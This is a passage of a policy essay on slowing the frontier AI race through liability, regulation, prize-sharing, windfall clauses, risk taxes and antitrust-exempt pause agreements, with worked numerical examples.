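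The delay example shows which promises are likely to last. A developer that promised to install the safeguard would still gain $220 million by breaking its word, so a promise to wait three months is fragile. A promise to report incidents costs far less and gives rivals no extra time. An accord can also hold if developers are so worried about a shared danger that each would rather wait if the others do, as in the RAND model. They then mainly need to see what the others are doing, which outside auditors could help with.

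Breaking a voluntary accord carries no legal penalty, but after June no developer could assume it could refuse to cooperate without consequences. The government had already shown that it could use export controls against a model it disliked.

| Tool | What triggers it | Who checks | What happens on breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal practice since June 2026 | A classified test of hacking ability, or official concern | National security agencies and the Commerce Department | Export controls or pressure to limit the release |
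| MONITOR Act | The release of an advanced model | Independent verifiers | The government can block the model |
| SAFE AI Act | Internal use or release, with limits on growth if CAISI requires them | Government evaluators inside the company | Civil penalties, a blocked release or an emergency halt |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | More than 10²⁶ training operations, with extra duties for larger companies | Licensed private verifiers for the largest developers | Up to $1 million a day per violation, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |
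| Voluntary accord | The company's own agreement | Auditors that the company hires | Bad publicity or political pressure |

The fines in FRONTIER's July version would be larger than those in state laws, which cap the total at $1 million to $3 million according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. They could still be too small to stop a race. A developer that skipped a safeguard for 90 days would owe at most $90 million for a single violation, less than half of the $220 million it gained by rushing. Defying an emergency order for the same period could cost $900 million, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

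### Small developers and rivals abroad

Rules with high fixed costs can protect large companies from new competitors. If an evaluation costs $50 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue can easily afford it, but a startup may be unable to enter the market. To avoid this, the July version of FRONTIER required a private verifier only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

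Those thresholds leave out small developers that have dangerous models but no money to pay for a disaster, the companies that liability deters least. Emergency orders would still apply to them if they had used enough computing power. But the July summary lets the regulator raise the computing threshold and does not mention lowering it, so a developer that learned to train dangerous models with less computing power could stay below it. A threshold based on what a model can do, like the hacking test in the June executive order, would fit the danger better, but somebody would have to test a model to know whether the law covered it.

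Foreign rivals are a harder problem. Stratfor warned in June that the administration's limits on releases and exports could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies develop and sell competing models. Loesel (2026) recalls in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* that Trump had made a similar argument when he returned to office and cancelled a Biden-era order requiring developers to share safety test results.

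Common rules do have the limit described in the objection. In the delay example, the two developers keep their customers because nobody else is ready to serve them. If a third developer in a country without the rule can release during those three months, both lose business to it and have the same reason to rush as before.

How serious this is depends on how far behind the foreign developer is and on the kind of rule. A foreign developer six months behind can't exploit a single three-month delay, though it could exploit several. An inspector who works alongside the engineers may delay a developer very little, whereas the June ban directly stopped foreign customers from buying an American model, so Stratfor's warning applies much more clearly to the ban.

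A country can also make foreign companies follow its rules as a condition of selling there. FRONTIER's July version covered any developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which would presumably include a Chinese company with American customers. Neither that rule nor liability could control what the company sold elsewhere or stop people from copying published weights across borders.

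More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a July statement called Pacing the Frontier. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Many of them could become rich if their own company beat its competitors. Their request suggests that they would accept limits that also bound those competitors, although signing a statement requires no sacrifice.

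### Models that developers use without releasing

A rule that applies only at release can shift the race to models used inside the companies. A developer waiting for approval can still use its unreleased model to write code and design the next one. It may even prefer to keep the model internal, because competitors can't study it there. An unreleased model can also do serious damage, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

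As Hashim and colleagues describe it, MONITOR's licence applies when a company wants to release a model. Under the SAFE AI Act, models would also be tested before internal use. The July version of FRONTIER relied on reports and emergency orders, and it required large developers to report catastrophic risks from models they used internally. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that after the break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, also wanted to add requirements on containing models.

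Enforcing any such rule is difficult because officials can see a public release but not an internal one. A resident inspector has a clear advantage here over a verifier who arrives twice a year. Developers also run experimental versions of their models all the time, and requiring approval for every version would cause a delay far longer than three months. A workable rule would probably require approval only when a developer gives a model new powers, such as access to the internet or to its own training code.

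### Trading protection from lawsuits for meeting standards

Some proposals would protect developers from liability if they follow safety standards. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, made one in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Governments would license private bodies to certify developers. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models. The scheme would give developers predictable rules, which certifiers could update faster than legislatures or courts could.

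The value of this bargain depends on how much liability a developer would otherwise face. In the example without the delay, certification requires the $120 million safeguard and removes $400 million of expected damages, so the developer joins. If it expects to pay for only 30% of the harm it causes, joining saves it $120 million in damages and it breaks even. If the safeguard also costs it $400 million in lost time, it would spend $520 million to avoid at most $400 million in damages, so it stays out. A voluntary shield therefore works worst in a close race and is worth little where liability is weak.

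A developer that does join has no reason to go beyond the standard. The safeguard leaves a 1% chance of a $10 billion harm, and after certification the victims bear that entire expected loss of $100 million. Shavell raised this problem in 1984, arguing that following a regulation should not automatically protect a company from liability, because a company with unusually dangerous operations would then ignore any precaution the regulation left out.

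Illinois Senate Bill 3444, which OpenAI backed in 2026, would have protected developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did $1 billion in property damage, provided they published safety and transparency reports and did not cause the disaster intentionally or recklessly. Publishing a report costs far less than the safeguard, so a developer that had published one could save $120 million by carelessly omitting the safeguard without losing its protection. The bill would also have covered the harms for which deterrence is already weakest. Trahan's office listed a different Illinois measure, SB 315, among state frontier-safety statutes in July.

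The June draft that preceded FRONTIER had a narrower shield that protected verifiers but not developers. Perhaps few firms would agree to examine frontier models if one missed flaw could bankrupt them. But a verifier that can't be sued has only its licence and reputation to lose when it approves a dangerous model, so it matters more that developers don't choose their own verifiers.

### Using rules and liability together

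Rules and liability can each make the other work better. In the delay example, if inspectors catch nine in ten violations, the fine needed to deter cheating is about $245 million when the developer also expects to pay for any harm, and about $578 million without liability. Liability makes cheating less attractive, so the regulator can use smaller fines or fewer inspectors.

Rules also help claimants, because compulsory audits and incident reports create evidence claimants could not otherwise get. If the law requires a test, a developer can no longer protect itself in court by choosing not to run it, which was Ramakrishnan's main worry about liability. How much this helps depends on who can see the results. FRONTIER's July version would have sent audit reports to the federal attorney general and participating states, and a redacted copy to the public.

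The SAFE AI Act combines the two most fully, since it would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, such as an agent hacking a stranger without being told to.

A federal rule can also replace liability if Congress uses it to override state law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September Senate negotiators were considering a bill that would make developers design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models, but would override state AI laws. Whether victims would lose anything depends on which state laws it overrode. If it overrode only rules about safety reports, victims could still bring ordinary negligence claims. The July version of FRONTIER would have prevented states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting,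 but would have kept generally applicable laws. None of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws.

Adding liability may help only modestly where a regulator is already strong. Polinsky and Shavell found little sign that lawsuits made small aircraft safer when the government already certified them. But AI regulators will know less about their subject than aviation officials do, at least for some years, so they are more likely to leave out an important precaution. Commenting on one blueprint for federal rules, the Institute for Security and Technology argues that liability for severe harms would give a developer's other obligations consequences, provided there is no blanket exemption. It also points out that the blueprint states this only as a principle, so somebody still has to decide what a victim would need to prove.

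## Changing what winning is worth

Developers rush because coming first pays much better than coming second. A penalty for harm makes rushing more expensive but leaves the prize as large as before. Governments could instead shrink the prize by sharing or taxing it, or change how many companies compete for it.

### Sharing the prize with the loser

In Tan's model of a race to release AGI, a safe system is worth V to the winner and nothing to the loser. Suppose the winner has to give the loser a share S. As before, π is the chance that the system is safe, D is what each competitor loses in a catastrophe, and I is the cost of releasing first. The two positions are then worth:

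- Leading: (1 − S)·π·V − (1 − π)·D − I
- Following: S·π·V − (1 − π)·D

The expected loss from a catastrophe still cancels out. Leading is better when (1 − 2S)·π·V is greater than I, so the release threshold is I/((1 − 2S)·π). The share S is doubled because each dollar the winner pays the loser makes winning worth a dollar less and losing worth a dollar more.

With the earlier invented numbers (I = 10, π = 0.8 and D = 100), the threshold without sharing was 12.5, and the best threshold for both competitors together was 62.5. Reaching 62.5 requires 1 − 2S = 10/(0.8 × 62.5) = 0.2, so the loser's share, S, must be 40%.

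| Loser's share (invented numbers) | Calculation | Release threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 10/(1 × 0.8) | 12.5 |
| 20% | 10/(0.6 × 0.8) | 20.8 |
| 40% | 10/(0.2 × 0.8) | 62.5 |
| 45% | 10/(0.1 × 0.8) | 125 |
| 50% | Winning pays no more than losing | None, because each would rather let the other pay to release |

Sharing has two practical advantages over a penalty. The winner owes money only if its system is safe and valuable, so it should be able to pay. The share also can't exceed the prize. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, the penalty needed would rise from 200 to 2,000, but the loser's share would rise only from 40% to about 49%. A government could also combine the two. For example, a penalty of 100 and a share of 20% give a threshold of 62.5.

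Getting the share right is harder. An extra five percentage points doubles the threshold to 125, which would hold back systems worth releasing. Tan thinks erring on the side of holding systems back is sensible when the alternative is ruin, because society can recover from a delay. That is a good argument about extinction, but some harm from delay is permanent, such as the deaths of patients waiting for a new treatment.

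The result also assumes only two rivals. With five equal developers, all of whom would suffer in a catastrophe, the winner would have to give each of the other four about 18% and keep only 27%. Companies might then join the race just to collect a share, or stop spending on research and wait for someone else to win. Someone would also have to decide who counted as a competitor.

Sharing also doesn't remove the motive of developers who think they are safer than their rivals. If a developer estimates its own chance of success at 80% and its rival's at 75%, a 40% share gives a threshold of only about 28.

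The biggest practical problem is enforcement. Tan describes prize-sharing as a kind of treaty, but a company or country with AGI might be too powerful for anyone to make it share. Military dominance is also harder to divide than profits.

### Windfall clauses

Tan suggests using a windfall clause to share the prize. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies sign a binding promise to donate part of any extremely large profits. A longer report with the same title (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) suggests that a windfall might mean annual profits of at least 1% of the world's economic output.

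The donation would rise with profits, like an income tax.

| Profits as a share of world output | Share of profits in this range that the company donates |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In one example, a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It would donate about $488 billion, or just under 10% of that profit.

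This money goes to good causes rather than to the losing developer, so it makes winning less attractive without making losing more attractive. In Tan's model, a winner that gave 40% to charity would have a threshold of only 20.8. It would have to give 80% to reach 62.5. A donation of just under 10% raises the threshold from 12.5 to about 13.9, so the clause as O'Keefe and colleagues drafted it would hardly slow the race. They designed it mainly to reduce inequality, keep societies stable and help people who lose their jobs.

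*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) reaches a more hopeful result by assuming that developers care where the donations go. In its model, each developer gives up some speed to be safer, and the fastest wins. The leader chooses its level of safety based on how far ahead it is and how strongly it wants to avoid losing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader has a capability advantage of 0.2 and considers losing to its rival half as bad as a disaster. It then chooses a level of safety that gives a 40% chance (0.2/0.5) of avoiding disaster. Now suppose both developers promise to donate about 71% of the prize, and each considers donating the whole prize 40% as bad as a disaster. Losing now matters less to the leader, because most of the prize goes to the same causes whoever wins, so it makes its system completely safe. The leader also gains,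 because a certain prize is worth about 0.71 to it after the donation, while a 40% chance of the full prize was worth 0.4.

Bova and colleagues find that developers would often benefit from joining such a clause, especially in a dangerous race with many competitors. Developers would also rarely want to leave once they learned who was ahead, although the leader might ask for a weaker version.

But if developers value the donations no more than a disaster, the clause has no effect on safety in this model. A founder who wants AI to benefit everyone may value the donations highly, but most investors probably would not. Bova and colleagues also have the clause take effect only after every competitor has signed, so one company could block it by refusing.

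The clause was easier to sign when huge profits seemed remote. American directors have to act in their company's interests, and O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a promise with a low expected cost meets this duty. They calculate that a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards costs about $650 million today, around 60% more than the most generous American corporate donor gave in 2015. If the company thought the chance was 20%, the cost would be about $13 billion, and much more if it expected the profits sooner. Directors would find that harder to justify, even though the clause matters more when huge profits are more likely.

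*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that the clause would mainly benefit companies' managers, who would end up with more effective wealth and power than under ordinary corporate governance. A chief executive who could influence how the company gave away hundreds of billions of dollars might find winning more attractive, even as it became less attractive to shareholders.

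### Taxing profits

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxes might be better overall. A tax also applies to companies that would never sign a voluntary promise, and elected governments decide how to spend it. But the windfall clause needs only the companies' agreement, and it can send money to other countries.

An ordinary profits tax might not slow a race, because companies can deduct their costs. If the government took 80% of a developer's profits but also covered 80% of its losses, the tax would shrink the gain from leading and the cost of release by the same proportion, so the threshold in Tan's model would stay at 12.5. To raise the threshold, the government would have to tax what the winner earned without letting it deduct the cost of the race. That would also discourage harmless research and give developers a strong reason to move their profits abroad.

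### Taxing risk

A tax on risk would charge every developer for the danger it creates, whether or not anyone gets hurt. In the safeguard example, leaving out the delay, the developer would pay $400 million in tax if it released its model without the safeguard and $100 million if it released the model with it, so it would buy the safeguard for $120 million. Nobody would have to win a lawsuit, and the developer would not need $10 billion to pay damages.

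But the government would have to know that the safeguard cut the chance of harm from 4% to 1%. If officials badly underestimated the danger, the safeguard would save the developer too little tax to be worth buying. Weil rejects such a tax for AI because officials can't measure how much danger a particular decision adds.

Weil's proposal for punitive damages requires a similar estimate, though a jury would make it only after a system had failed. A tax has the advantage that developers would pay it even if no small failure came before the catastrophe. A government could instead tax computing power, which is easier to measure, but a careful developer would then pay as much as a careless one for the same training run.

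Even a perfectly accurate tax would leave the race unchanged in the delay example. The safeguard costs the developer $520 million, including the three months it loses, but saves only $300 million in tax. The government would have to charge at least another $220 million for releasing without the safeguard, which would amount to a safety rule with a fixed fine.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study when firms should adopt a risky new technology in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In their model, the technology makes the economy grow faster, but society learns only over time how dangerous it is. They find that adoption should start slowly and speed up as the danger looks smaller. Firms adopt too quickly because they don't bear all the damage. If the damage grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster growth in the technology is a reason to adopt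 it more slowly, since there is more to lose.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that applying the same rule to every sector helps but is usually not enough. A single tax would be too high for a model that writes advertisements and too low for one that runs a power grid. Their approach seems practical to apply to deployers, because a regulator can see whether a hospital or a power company uses AI. It would have less effect on developers racing to build the next model, who could continue their work internally while other industries waited.

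### When lawsuits turned into a tax on cigarettes

In November 1998 the four largest American cigarette makers settled lawsuits by 46 states seeking to recover what they had spent treating smokers. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, to keep paying after that, and to accept limits on advertising. A broader tobacco bill had failed in the Senate that June. So lawsuits can sometimes produce an industry-wide charge when legislators fail to agree on one.

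The payments were supposed to compensate for past harm, but the yearly total rises and falls with the number of cigarettes the companies ship, and they divide it by market share. A company therefore pays more for each extra pack it sells, as it would under a tax. The largest makers raised wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack as soon as they had signed, so smokers paid much of the bill.

Cigarette sales fell by about a tenth between 1998 and 1999. The settlement was probably not the only cause, because smoking was already declining and California raised its cigarette tax by 50 cents a pack in January 1999.

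Companies outside the settlement could have undercut the ones that had signed. To prevent this, states passed laws that made outsiders set aside a similar amount per pack for 25 years, in case anyone won a claim against them. Small makers still gained market share, partly because, until states closed the loophole, those that sold in only a few states could get most of the money back early. Some existing small companies that joined the settlement within 90 days paid nothing on sales up to roughly their old market share, an exemption that later newcomers could not get.

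The states also came to depend on the money. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict, and the company warned that it might miss its next settlement payment. Attorneys general from dozens of states asked for a smaller bond. Governments that received a large share of AI profits might likewise hesitate to stop a dangerous release.

States could conceivably reach a similar settlement with AI developers, who would pay for each use of their models. Prices would rise and people would use AI less. But AI developers, unlike cigarette makers, are racing to release new products, and if they all passed the same charge on to their customers, the first to release would keep most of its advantage. The cigarette payments also didn't depend on how harmful each brand was. To encourage safety, a charge on AI would need to be higher for more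 dangerous models.

### Fewer competitors

Competition authorities affect the race when they decide whether companies may merge. In the model that Bova and colleagues use, fewer competitors are safer. With the settings they treat as typical, the chance of disaster is 23% with two developers, 45% with five and 65% with ten. With more developers, the leader is usually only slightly ahead of the next one, so it gives up more safety to stay in front. These figures illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts.

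A single developer would have no rivals to race, so in Tan's model it would wait for a threshold of 37.5 instead of 12.5. It would still release too early because it ignores what other people lose in a catastrophe. It could also charge what it liked, and a government that relied on its models would struggle to discipline it. O'Keefe and colleagues already worry that AI could become a global oligopoly, with most of the wealth going to a few companies' shareholders.

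Mergers seem a poor way to slow the race. They are hard to undo, and a merger between American developers would leave Chinese ones competing as before. Breaking up the leading companies would spread power more widely, but it could also make the race closer.

### Agreements to slow down

Competitors could instead stay separate and agree to slow down together. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced models. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea within nine hours. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know the proposal was a bid to capture the regulators or an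 election stunt.

Six days later, four paying users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development (TechSpot, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers*). Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one.

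The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they condemn some types of agreement, such as those between competitors to limit output, without considering the reasons for them. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could put a joint pause in this category, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

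Safety might not be a defence even if a court weighed the benefits. An engineers' association once banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for people. Felstead thinks courts might treat AI more generously, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never dealt with the developers.

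The legal risk depends on how the companies design the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause work on it, and other developers would pause work on similar models until somebody had found a fix. Felstead compares several versions:

| Version | Legal risk | Likely effect on the race |
| --- | --- | --- |
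| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement | Weak, because rivals may carry on |
| Each developer signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, which tests models and triggers pauses | Moderate, because one developer's failure still stops another's work | Stronger, if every leading developer signs |
| The developers sign a formal agreement with one another | High, because it openly limits output | Strongest, if they can check and punish cheating |

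Each developer would still gain by secretly breaking an agreement, so the developers would need inspections and penalties. Both help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement exists.

Fear of litigation can stop an agreement that a court would have allowed. Felstead argued in Lawfare in March that perceived risk alone deters cautious companies from cooperating on safety. A company that loses an antitrust case owes three times the damages, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government approves of the pause. Even a company that expects to win may prefer to avoid years in court.

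One response is an exemption from antitrust law, which Weil has said may be justified to calm the race. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for one "a ruse". That suspicion is reasonable, since companies could also use a joint delay to limit competition. At a minimum, an exemption would need to cover only defined dangers, end after a fixed period and exclude discussion of prices.

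Official guidance would be easier to obtain than a new law. On 23 February 2026, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission asked for public comments on collaborations between competitors, and the Mercatus Center welcomed the inquiry. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts the Chamber consulted in November opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance. Some suggested that the agencies could review a specific plan and say in advance whether they would challenge it. The Chamber is a business lobby and published only a selection of anonymous answers, so this is weak evidence of what antitrust experts in general think. Even if the agencies approved a plan, private plaintiffs and states could still sue.

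Felstead's cleanest solution is for Congress to require developers to stop when their models reach specified levels of danger, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Such a law would also bind American developers that refused to join an agreement, but it would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei accepts that American companies can safely slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese developers.
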